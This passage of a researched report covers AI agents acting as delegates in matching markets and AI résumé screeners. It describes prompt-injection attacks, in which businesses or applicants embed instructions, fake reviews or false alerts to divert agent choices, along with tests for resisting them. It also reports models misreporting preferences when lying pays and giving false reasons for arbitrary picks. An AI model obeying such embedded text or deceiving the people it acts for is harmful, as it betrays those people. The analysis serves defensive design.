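In this example, a long chain of rejections under deferred acceptance leaves every applicant without her first choice. The efficiency-adjusted version helps four applicants and hurts none, but its matching is unstable. Applicant 1 and her first-choice employer form a blocking pair, because that employer prefers her to applicant 5, the applicant it is matched with.

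Under the Boston mechanism, applicant 5 can get her fourth choice instead of her fifth and last by falsely ranking it first. Her lie drops applicant 3 from her first choice to her last. Deferred acceptance would have given applicant 5 the same job if she had ranked her choices honestly.

### How often models told the truth

Hoshino and colleagues used two models, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built five sets of preferences, each for five applicants and five employers, with one place per employer. They presented every market in three framings: job-seekers and companies, students and high schools, and parents and nurseries. They ran each combination of model, mechanism, preferences and framing 100 times.

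Each applicant's delegate saw everyone's preferences, which made a profitable lie as easy to find as possible. The prompt explained the procedure without naming it or mentioning whether honesty was the best strategy. A report counted as truthful only if the whole list matched the applicant's true preferences.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Truthful lists, people | Truthful lists, models |
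|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
| Boston | No | Widespread misreporting | By far the lowest rate |

The human figures in the first two rows come from an experiment by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten. Hoshino and colleagues copied its instructions and averaged the models' results over two sets of preferences comparable to the experiment's. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so those comparisons are less exact.

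The appendix gives the same instructions for deferred acceptance and for its efficiency-adjusted version. This is probably a copying error, because the models reported truthfully at clearly different rates under the two mechanisms in almost every setting, and they would not have done so if the prompts had been identical.

People reported their preferences more honestly under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which is not strategy-proof, than under standard deferred acceptance, which is. Language models were more honest under the standard version, as theory predicts. A school district that chose the efficiency-adjusted version because families answer it honestly could not assume that language models reporting for those families would do so too.

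The results for top trading cycles fit the theory less well. Honesty is always the best strategy under this mechanism, yet Gemini was usually less truthful under it than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted version, but less so than under deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood a complicated rule or looked too hard for a clever strategy. In some experiments, people reported truthfully under top trading cycles about as often as Gemini did, or more often.

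These mistakes affected the matches. A matching is efficient for applicants if no applicant can do better without another doing worse. In three of the five sets of preferences, truthful lists would have produced an efficient matching under deferred acceptance, its adjusted version and top trading cycles. In two of those three sets, deferred acceptance produced efficient matchings more often than the other mechanisms because delegates misreported preferences less under it.

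Truthfulness also varied with the framing, which changed only the names of the participants and the market. GPT-5.2 was less truthful as a job-seeker than as a student or a parent. Averaged over both models, truthfulness was 3.8 percentage points lower in the job market than in the high-school market. That average seems to count the study's negotiation markets, where nobody submits a list, as zeros. Without them, the gap would be about five points.

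The models sometimes named the mechanism or mentioned its best strategy in their written reasoning, although the prompt did neither. They had presumably learned this from texts about matching theory. Their honesty under deferred acceptance may therefore partly reflect how much economists have written about it, and they would have no such writing to draw on for a company's own untested matching rule.

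### Negotiation without a mechanism

Hoshino and colleagues also let models on both sides negotiate in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds. In one version the software paired them at random each round, and in the other the applicants chose whom to approach.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every setting. Random pairing never did so in more than 60%. When applicants chose their partners, the rate stayed below 70% in most settings but reached 99% or 100% in three. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99% of runs in every setting, compared with at most 46% for negotiation in random pairs.

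The delegates knew one another's true preferences, so deception about them can't explain the poor results. One likely cause is that each agreement became final immediately, the problem deferred acceptance was designed to avoid.

### How well the models exploited weaknesses

Models often misreported preferences under the Boston mechanism, and this usually worked. In the market shown above, the delegate for applicant 5 frequently misreported, and doing so usually got her a match at least as good as an honest list would have. In experiments with people, many participants also misreported under this mechanism, but they often failed to find a misreport that would have helped them.

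The results for the efficiency-adjusted version are less alarming. Two sets of preferences allowed an applicant to gain by lying, but the models tried to manipulate the mechanism more often than they succeeded, and many of their lies left their own applicants worse off. Newer models, or GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched on, might find lies that these two models missed. But real delegates would know less about their rivals' preferences, which would make profitable lies harder to find.

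Models' honesty under deferred acceptance doesn't show that they are honest in general. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which proposes penalties for dishonest sellers, summarises earlier experiments in which models in markets became less truthful when lying was profitable. The difference in honesty between deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism fits this pattern. An organisation that expects models to submit preference lists therefore has more reason to choose a strategy-proof mechanism.

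### Whether honesty is obviously best

People misreport their preferences even when they can't gain by it and the stakes are high. Alex Rees-Jones found in 2018 that some applicants in the American residency match submitted rankings that conflicted with other evidence of what they wanted.

One explanation is that strategy-proofness can be hard to see. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter property called obvious strategy-proofness. As Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) explain in *Engineering Simplicity*, it requires that at each point where a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result she could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best result she could get by departing.

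In an auction where the price rises steadily, a bidder has an obviously best strategy, which is to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to her. She can't lose money this way, and if she leaves earlier she gets nothing. Honesty is also the best strategy in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but a bidder has to think through the possible rival bids to see why. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) credits Li with arguing, from theory and experiments, that non-experts can recognise an obviously best strategy.

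Deferred acceptance generally lacks obvious strategy-proofness. Suppose an applicant who prefers X to Y to Z considers putting Y first. Her honest list might get her Z, while the false one might get her Y, so the worst result of the honest list is worse than the best result of the false one. To see that honesty is still best, she has to notice that whenever the false list would get her Y, the honest one would get her Y or X.

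Random serial dictatorship is obviously strategy-proof if each applicant picks when her turn comes, since she can take her favourite of what is left. Hoshino and colleagues instead had the models submit whole lists in advance, where even an honest applicant might end up with her last choice. The models were still almost perfectly truthful, so a simple rule seems to have been enough to get truthful reports.

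Zhu and colleagues tested whether a simpler format or an explanation helps models. They used four older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, in markets with four students and four schools. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four lists.

| Addition to the prompt | Pairs in the wrong order |
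|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| A description of what happens after each acceptance or rejection | 1.7% |
| A statement that a rejection only moves the student to her next choice | 0.2% |

Asking the models to plan through the rounds or think about other students' beliefs made their choices worse overall. Telling them the fact that makes honest reporting safe helped more than asking them to reason harder.

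The researchers also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, which was possible because they restricted how the schools ranked students. It asks one student at a time whether a given school is her favourite of those remaining. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 in 194. Each student's true ranking was in the prompt, so some of these errors may have been misreadings rather than attempts at strategy. Error rates for single answers and whole lists aren't comparable, so the experiment doesn't show whether the step-by-step version was better.

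The comparison is clearer in auctions, where all four models bid closer to their true values when the price rose step by step than when they submitted a sealed bid. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that describing a sealed-bid auction in terms of a rising price made models that don't reason before answering more truthful, as it does people. A reasoning model was already truthful. More capable models in Zhu and colleagues' tests were also nearly truthful without help, so confusion about simple mechanisms may be temporary.

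A delegate can also submit a false list because it misunderstood the person it works for, and a strategy-proof mechanism can't correct that error. These experiments avoided the problem by giving each model its preferences in writing. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) proposes language models that help students express their preferences over courses. It reports better allocations with less mental effort for students, but recommends careful study before anyone adopts the method.

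### Attacks on predictions of preferences

Applicants often don't know which employer or school would suit them, and software can help them predict it. *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2021) shows how these predictions give employers and schools a way to influence applicants' preference lists.

In Ionescu and colleagues' model, new students enter the market each year, while the schools stay the same. A program uses the results of similar students in recent years to predict how well a student would do at each school, and students use the predictions to rank the schools. A school can therefore treat some of its current students worse to discourage similar students from applying. They call this an adversarial interaction attack, and give the example of a town that delays hiring refugees who are hard to integrate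 so that an algorithm will send it fewer of them.

The attack can be very cheap. Knowledge runs from 0 to 5, and a school can raise any student to 5. If a student arrives at level a and leaves at level o, the school's benefit is

o − 0.95(o − a).

A student who arrives at 0 and leaves at 5 is worth 0.25 to the school, and one who arrives at 3 and leaves at 5 is worth 3.1. If the school raises the weaker student only to 4.8, it loses 0.01, but the program then predicts slightly worse results at that school for similar students. If other schools still raise such students to 5, this small difference can be enough to make weaker students rank the attacking school lower. Each time a student who arrives at 3 takes the place of one who arrives at 0, the school gains 2.85.

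In simulations with as many students as places, one attacking school increased its benefit by more than 50% under deferred acceptance with priorities set by lottery. More accurate and more trusted predictions increased the gain from attacking. When students instead chose in order of their entry scores, attacking no longer benefited the school. Ionescu and colleagues conclude that market designers should consider letting schools express their preferences freely, since a school that can rank students openly has less need to drive some of them away.

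Attacks can also spread between schools. With two schools, each responded to the other's attacks with stronger ones until neither helped its weakest students at all. Both schools ended up worse off than if neither had attacked. Students' average results fell by 43.2%, with the entire loss among those who had arrived with the lowest scores.

These results come from a simulation in which all schools are equally good and no parent or inspector notices the neglect. The students always report their true preferences, so a strategy-proof mechanism has no false reports to prevent. A delegate that ranked employers by how earlier recruits had fared would be open to the same attack.

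### Delegates that the other side deceives

A business can also mislead a delegate directly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. Models acting for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with models acting for the businesses, compared their offers and paid. Each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price.

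Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards or customer reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, or instructions to choose the business. The strongest version combined an instruction with a false emergency alert about the competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did too, though the false emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, embedded instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models. Defences against embedded instructions would not stop a false award, because it contains no instruction.

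A business could also win without lying, by making its offer first. All the models chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some tests. A fast business therefore had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a slow one.

Returning 100 businesses per search instead of three didn't help either. The customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, however many the search returned.

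A job-seeker's delegate with the same habit would accept the first reasonable offer, and she and a slower employer could then form a blocking pair. Deferred acceptance with employers proposing avoids this by holding her best offer so far until no better one can arrive. A clearinghouse that used it would therefore protect her from a delegate that accepts too early, but not from an employer's false description of the job.

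*Toolflation* (2026) studies markets in which sellers' models rewrite descriptions of software tools and buyers' models choose from those descriptions alone. It compares each choice with the tools' recorded results. It calls the distortion spontaneous, meaning that the sellers' models exaggerate without training or pressure to do so.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), a client's model chooses between two bidders in hiring and other settings. Its prompt limits it to the transcript of what the bidders wrote and has it check whether each promised to meet the requirements. A false promise therefore counts as much as a true one, and reading the transcript more carefully wouldn't reveal the difference.

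Text can mislead without making a false claim. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) distinguishes deception, which involves specific claims that are false or self-contradictory, from manipulation such as artificial urgency. Fact-checking can expose deception, but a delegate that prefers early offers may be especially easy to rush.

### A sincere list based on a false claim

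In the market of a, b and c, all three applicants truly prefer X to Y to Z, and every employer ranks a above b above c. Suppose delegates submit the applicants' lists, and Y convinces a's delegate that Y's job includes training, which it doesn't. The delegate then sincerely ranks Y above X.

Under applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, a now gets Y, b gets X and c stays at Z. Y now gets its first choice, and b moves up to hers. But a and X are a blocking pair, because a would prefer X to Y if she knew the truth, and X would prefer her to b. The delegate would get a perfect score on a test of truthful reporting, since it ranked the jobs exactly as it judged them.

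Applicant c misled X's screener in the same way, from the other side of the market. To prevent both errors, a's delegate would have had to check Y's claim about training, and X's screener would have had to check c's application, before either ranked anyone.

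## The properties a model-based screener needs

An employer that wants a trustworthy ranking has to check applicants' claims and know how the screener reacts to text it should ignore. Together, the security, information and design views of manipulation lead to six requirements, where d is a number of points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Requirement | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant text cannot change the rules | Add instructions to a résumé in several places and wordings; no score should move | A screener that looks for cheating also rejects more honest applicants |
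| Content no human can see has no effect | Score the whole file, then only what the drawn page shows; the scores should match | Software may delete faint but genuine text |
| Equal evidence gets equal rank, whoever or whatever wrote it | Have people and several models write up the same facts; the scores should match | The employer loses whatever the writing revealed |
| Better verified evidence never lowers an applicant's rank | Add one confirmed qualification and change nothing else | Someone has to confirm it |
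| No manipulation gains more than d points | Try every known trick on the same résumé and record the largest rise | Text that applicants control counts for less |
| A strategy-proof procedure collects preferences | A mathematical proof | The market needs a clearinghouse, and the guarantee covers only one side |

Only the last of these properties can be proved. The others concern how a language model behaves, and testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Separating the applicant's text from the instructions worked far better on some models than on others, so an employer has to test the model it uses. It should also record the scores of rival applicants in the same prompt, because an instruction in one applicant's text can lower those scores.

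The requirement about verified evidence complements the guarantee that, when applicants propose, a higher rank never hurts an applicant. The clearinghouse uses only the rankings, so this guarantee doesn't protect a nurse if the screener ranks her lower because she earned a certificate.

An employer also has to measure whether the screener can tell strong candidates from weak ones, because the five requirements that concern screening don't ensure that it can. A screener that ignored the applications and drew lots would meet all five, at least in terms of each applicant's chances, and nobody could manipulate it.

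### Measuring whether the better candidate wins

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* proposes a way to measure a screener's validity without relying on past hiring decisions, which may have been wrong. It divides a candidate's attributes into those that matter for the job and those that don't. A valid screener prefers a candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes and at least one more, and treats candidates with the same relevant attributes as equal.

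The researchers collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger version. For equal pairs, they reworded a résumé and added names or memberships suggesting a different race or gender. Nine models could choose either candidate or abstain, and the table shows results for five of these models. Each range reflects differences between résumés written by two models, and the last column covers software engineering jobs.

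| Model | Chose the stronger candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the stronger candidate, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B abstained so readily that it did well on equal pairs but often failed to choose the stronger candidate in unequal pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite fault. An employer that ran only one of the tests could approve a bad screener.

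For the median model, 93% of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions, so models seldom preferred the weaker candidate. An abstention does little harm if a person then reviews both files, but many systems have to produce a strict ranking. When two candidates were equal, the models sometimes chose arbitrarily and gave a false reason, such as better formatting.

These results probably overstate how well the tested models perform. On real résumés posted to Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. The two rules also don't cover the most common comparison in hiring, in which each candidate has something the other lacks. Models wrote both résumés in the main test's equal pairs, so the test couldn't detect the preference for machine-written over human text that other experiments found. However, larger and newer models generally did better, and today's models are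 newer than any of those tested.

### What a bound on manipulation buys

If manipulation adds at most d points, an applicant can overtake only rivals who are less than d points ahead of her. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the employer shortlists the top 50, which puts the cutoff at 95. If d is 5, only applicants with true scores between 90 and 95, about 50 people, could reach the cutoff through manipulation. If d is 30, about 300 people could, because the range extends down to 65.

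Not all the outsiders within reach would get in. Suppose each gains the full d points, the 50 applicants who deserve their places do nothing, and scores are capped at 100. If d is 5, the cutoff rises to 97.5, and 25 outsiders replace 25 deserving applicants. If d is 30, the 250 outsiders with true scores above 70 all reach 100, and the employer has to pick 50 of them at random.

| Largest gain from manipulation | Outsiders within reach | Deserving applicants displaced | Average true score of the shortlist |
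|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| 5 points | 50 | 25 | 96.3 |
| 30 points | 300 | 50 | 82.5 |

An employer can tolerate a small d even if it never catches anyone manipulating the screener, because reducing d from 30 to 5 removes most of the damage.

The bound also limits how unstable a matching can become. Suppose a clearinghouse finds a stable matching for the manipulated rankings, but applicant w and employer X are a blocking pair under the true ones. X must have hired someone, m, whose manipulated score was at least as high as w's. If s is an applicant's true score and g her gain from manipulation, then

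s(m) + g(m) ≥ s(w) + g(w).

Both gains lie between 0 and d, so s(w) − s(m) is at most d. Blocking pairs can still exist, but X would improve by at most d points in any of them.

The employer can establish d by capping the points a cover letter contributes, but not by testing, because a more patient applicant may find a better trick than the tester did. For example, the employer could score the letter in a separate prompt and let it contribute at most 10 points to the total. Even a letter with a command that the model obeys would then gain at most 10 points. This doesn't work if the model reads the letter and the CV together, because the letter could change how the model scores the CV. The cap also applies to an honest applicant whose letter is her best evidence.

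### Lotteries and human checks near the cutoff

Limiting how many points an applicant can gain by manipulation doesn't limit how much those points change the applicant's chances. If the cutoff is 95, an extra tenth of a point moves an applicant at 94.9 from certain rejection to a certain place on the shortlist.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, propose a lottery that avoids such jumps. A selection rule is L-smooth if changing one review score by δ changes the candidates' chances by at most Lδ in total. Their rule rejects everyone below a lower threshold and accepts everyone above an upper one. Between the thresholds, a candidate's chance rises linearly with her score. They prove that no equally smooth rule can do much better in the worst case. If an employer selects 5% of applicants, the guaranteed limit on its loss is about 5%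 above the theoretical minimum.

In the example with 1,000 applicants, the chance of getting a place could rise from 0 at a score of 90 to 1 at a score of 100, which fills 50 places on average. The table compares this rule with three others. The last two columns show the most that one applicant can raise their chance by manipulating, in percentage points, if nobody else does.

| Rule | Average true score of the shortlist, without manipulation | Increase from half a point | Increase from five points |
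|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 95 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Top 25 get in, next 50 draw lots for 25 places | 96.9 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance rises steadily from 90 to 100 | 96.7 | 5 | 50 |
| Everyone above 90 draws lots | 95.0 | 50 | 50 |

Lotteries with sharp boundaries still have a sudden jump in an applicant's chance of selection, but in a different place. Goldberg and colleagues tested two existing designs on reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and found that one extra point from one reviewer could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

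Even the steady lottery doesn't reduce the total gain from manipulation. With the cutoff, a five-point trick would turn certain rejection into a certain place for 50 applicants. With the steady lottery, the same trick would raise 150 applicants' chances of a place by at most 50 percentage points each, and their gains would still add up to 50 places. If manipulating costs an applicant 60% of the value of a place, the lottery deters everyone, but the 50 applicants who could gain under the cutoff still have a reason to manipulate. If manipulation is free, the lottery gives three times as many people a reason to try it.

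Randomizing some selections can reduce accuracy only slightly when scores near the cutoff are mostly noise. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, used Swiss data to simulate giving help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Selecting the people with the highest predicted risk was correct 63.3% of the time. Giving half the places to those with the highest predicted risk and the other half by weighted lottery to people near the cutoff lowered this accuracy by 0.8%. The loss would be larger for a very accurate screener.

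Jain and colleagues also defend lotteries as fair. Following the philosopher John Broome, they argue that someone whose claim to a place is only slightly weaker than another's should keep some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find this far from obvious, since fairness may require giving places to the people with the strongest claims.

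A human reviewer can recover the true shortlist without relying on chance. If manipulation can add at most d = 5 points to a score, and only applicants outside the true shortlist manipulate, at most 100 applicants can show a score above 95, including all 50 who deserve one. The reviewer reads those 100 files and removes the effects of manipulation. If d is 30, she has to read up to 350 files, which at ten minutes each takes about 58 hours instead of 17. She must also be able to recognise the true scores, which is realistic for hidden text but not for polished prose or an invented job that nobody calls to confirm.

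### Where the requirements conflict

A screener that gives equal evidence equal rank has to ignore presentation, even when it is informative, as tailored proposals on Freelancer.com were before ChatGPT. The employer therefore has to decide which attributes count for each job. The validity test checks only whether the screener follows that decision, not whether the decision is sensible.

Limiting how much small changes affect an applicant's chance conflicts with always choosing the better candidate. If two applicants on either side of the cutoff are nearly equal and the better one must always win, a tiny change that reverses their order moves one from certain acceptance to certain rejection. Under the steady lottery, better evidence never lowers an applicant's chance, but a slightly weaker rival may still get the place. In the example, an applicant who is ten or more points ahead can't lose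 to a weaker rival, because either she is sure of a place or the rival has no chance. Simple lotteries lack this protection. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that drawing lots among everyone above a threshold, as the European Research Council and the British Academy have done, can pass over a proposal that is clearly stronger than one that wins.

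Publishing the rule helps both auditors and manipulators. An applicant who knows the criteria and weights can contest a mistake, but she can also tailor her application to them. Secrecy protects less than it seems to, since language models gave effective advice in simulations without seeing the rule. An employer can also limit the harm from publication by capping the letter at, for example, 10 points, so that tailoring it can't gain an applicant more than that. It makes sense to publish the criteria, weights and test results, but to show the exact prompt and the hidden-text detector only to an auditor.

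Giving verified evidence more weight also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have little that anyone can confirm.

### When many employers use one screener

Many employers buy their screeners from the same few suppliers, and a trick that fools a shared screener works at every employer that uses it. An employer choosing a screener therefore has to consider which ones other employers use.

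Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of fooling any given screener, and an applicant applies to ten employers. With ten independent screeners, she has a 65% chance of fooling at least one. With a shared screener, her chance is 10%, but if she succeeds she fools all ten and can take her favourite. The average number of employers fooled is one in both cases, but a shared screener gives her more reason to search for a trick that works, because she can use it everywhere and pass it on to others.

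Hedden and Raghavan discuss this worry but don't consider it decisive. An applicant facing many different screeners might still do best by studying one of them and gaming it. They suggest combining several algorithms into one that averages their scores. With ten algorithms, a trick that adds 30 points to one score would raise the average by only 3, though it would still raise the average by 30 if it worked on all ten. A shared system also makes faults easier to find, and one repair protects every employer that uses it.

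Errors are a separate problem, which can arise even when nobody manipulates the screener. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, it can be rational for both firms to use the algorithm even though both would do better if neither did.

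In a small example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 when a firm does the ranking and by 0.46 when the algorithm does. A firm therefore ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
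|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Whatever the rival does, the algorithm is the better choice, so both firms use it and get 6.18 instead of 6.21. The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If it ranked the remaining candidates itself, it might notice a good one whom the first firm missed, but with the shared ranking it repeats the first firm's mistake.

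The loss in this case is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a bound on such losses that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also finds that welfare can improve drastically when firms account for their rivals' use of the same ranking instead of following it blindly.

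Shared errors matter more when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a stable matching in which all firms want the same applicants but see their value with some error. If the errors are independent, an applicant gets a job when her highest score at any firm passes a common cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the highest score sorts applicants almost perfectly, provided large errors are rare enough. If all firms share one score, adding firms does not reduce its errors. The same number of applicants find jobs, but more of them are weaker applicants. Those who are hired get jobs they like better on average, because an applicant with a high score gets offers from every firm and can take her first choice.

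The errors in Peng and Garg's model are random and equally likely to affect any applicant, whereas manipulation is deliberate and helps only the applicants who use it. If a few applicants use a trick that sometimes adds 30 points, and an applicant's outcome depends on the highest of many scores, each independent screener gives the trick another chance to work. Using varied screeners therefore cancels random errors much better than it cancels manipulation.

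Buying different language models may not produce much variety either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ones. The models tended to err in the same direction, especially the more accurate ones. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. In a simulation of a full matching market, firms hired best when they all used the latest models, despite the shared errors, so accuracy mattered more than variety.

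Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced part of the agreement among models to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They gave ten models pairs of candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, both before and after post-training, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten usually preferred the competitor. Post-training raised the share excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this increase came from better judgment, because the models also became more responsive to skills and experience. But they became less favourable to older applicants, by 3.6 percentage points on average, and afterwards excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones.

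Evidence from actual hiring comes from a technology older than language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed four million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all of them, more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so anyone who successfully cheated once would have benefited in every later application during that period.

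It is less clear how well tricks transfer between language models. The success of hidden instructions varied greatly between models, so a command that works on one may fail on another. Polished writing seems to transfer better, since most capable models rate it higher.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) cautions that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk, but a model that ranks applicants clearly is.

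Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their use. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden instruction fits that description well, and a hidden list of skills probably does too. Truthful rewriting is much harder to call an attack. The article sets no numerical limits, including on d.

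These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives one reason for the delay, which was to let companies have the technical standards before the duties begin. Work on those standards continues. The amendment also clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Under Article 111, the duties reach most such systems only once their design changes significantly, so some screeners now in use could escape them well beyond 2027.
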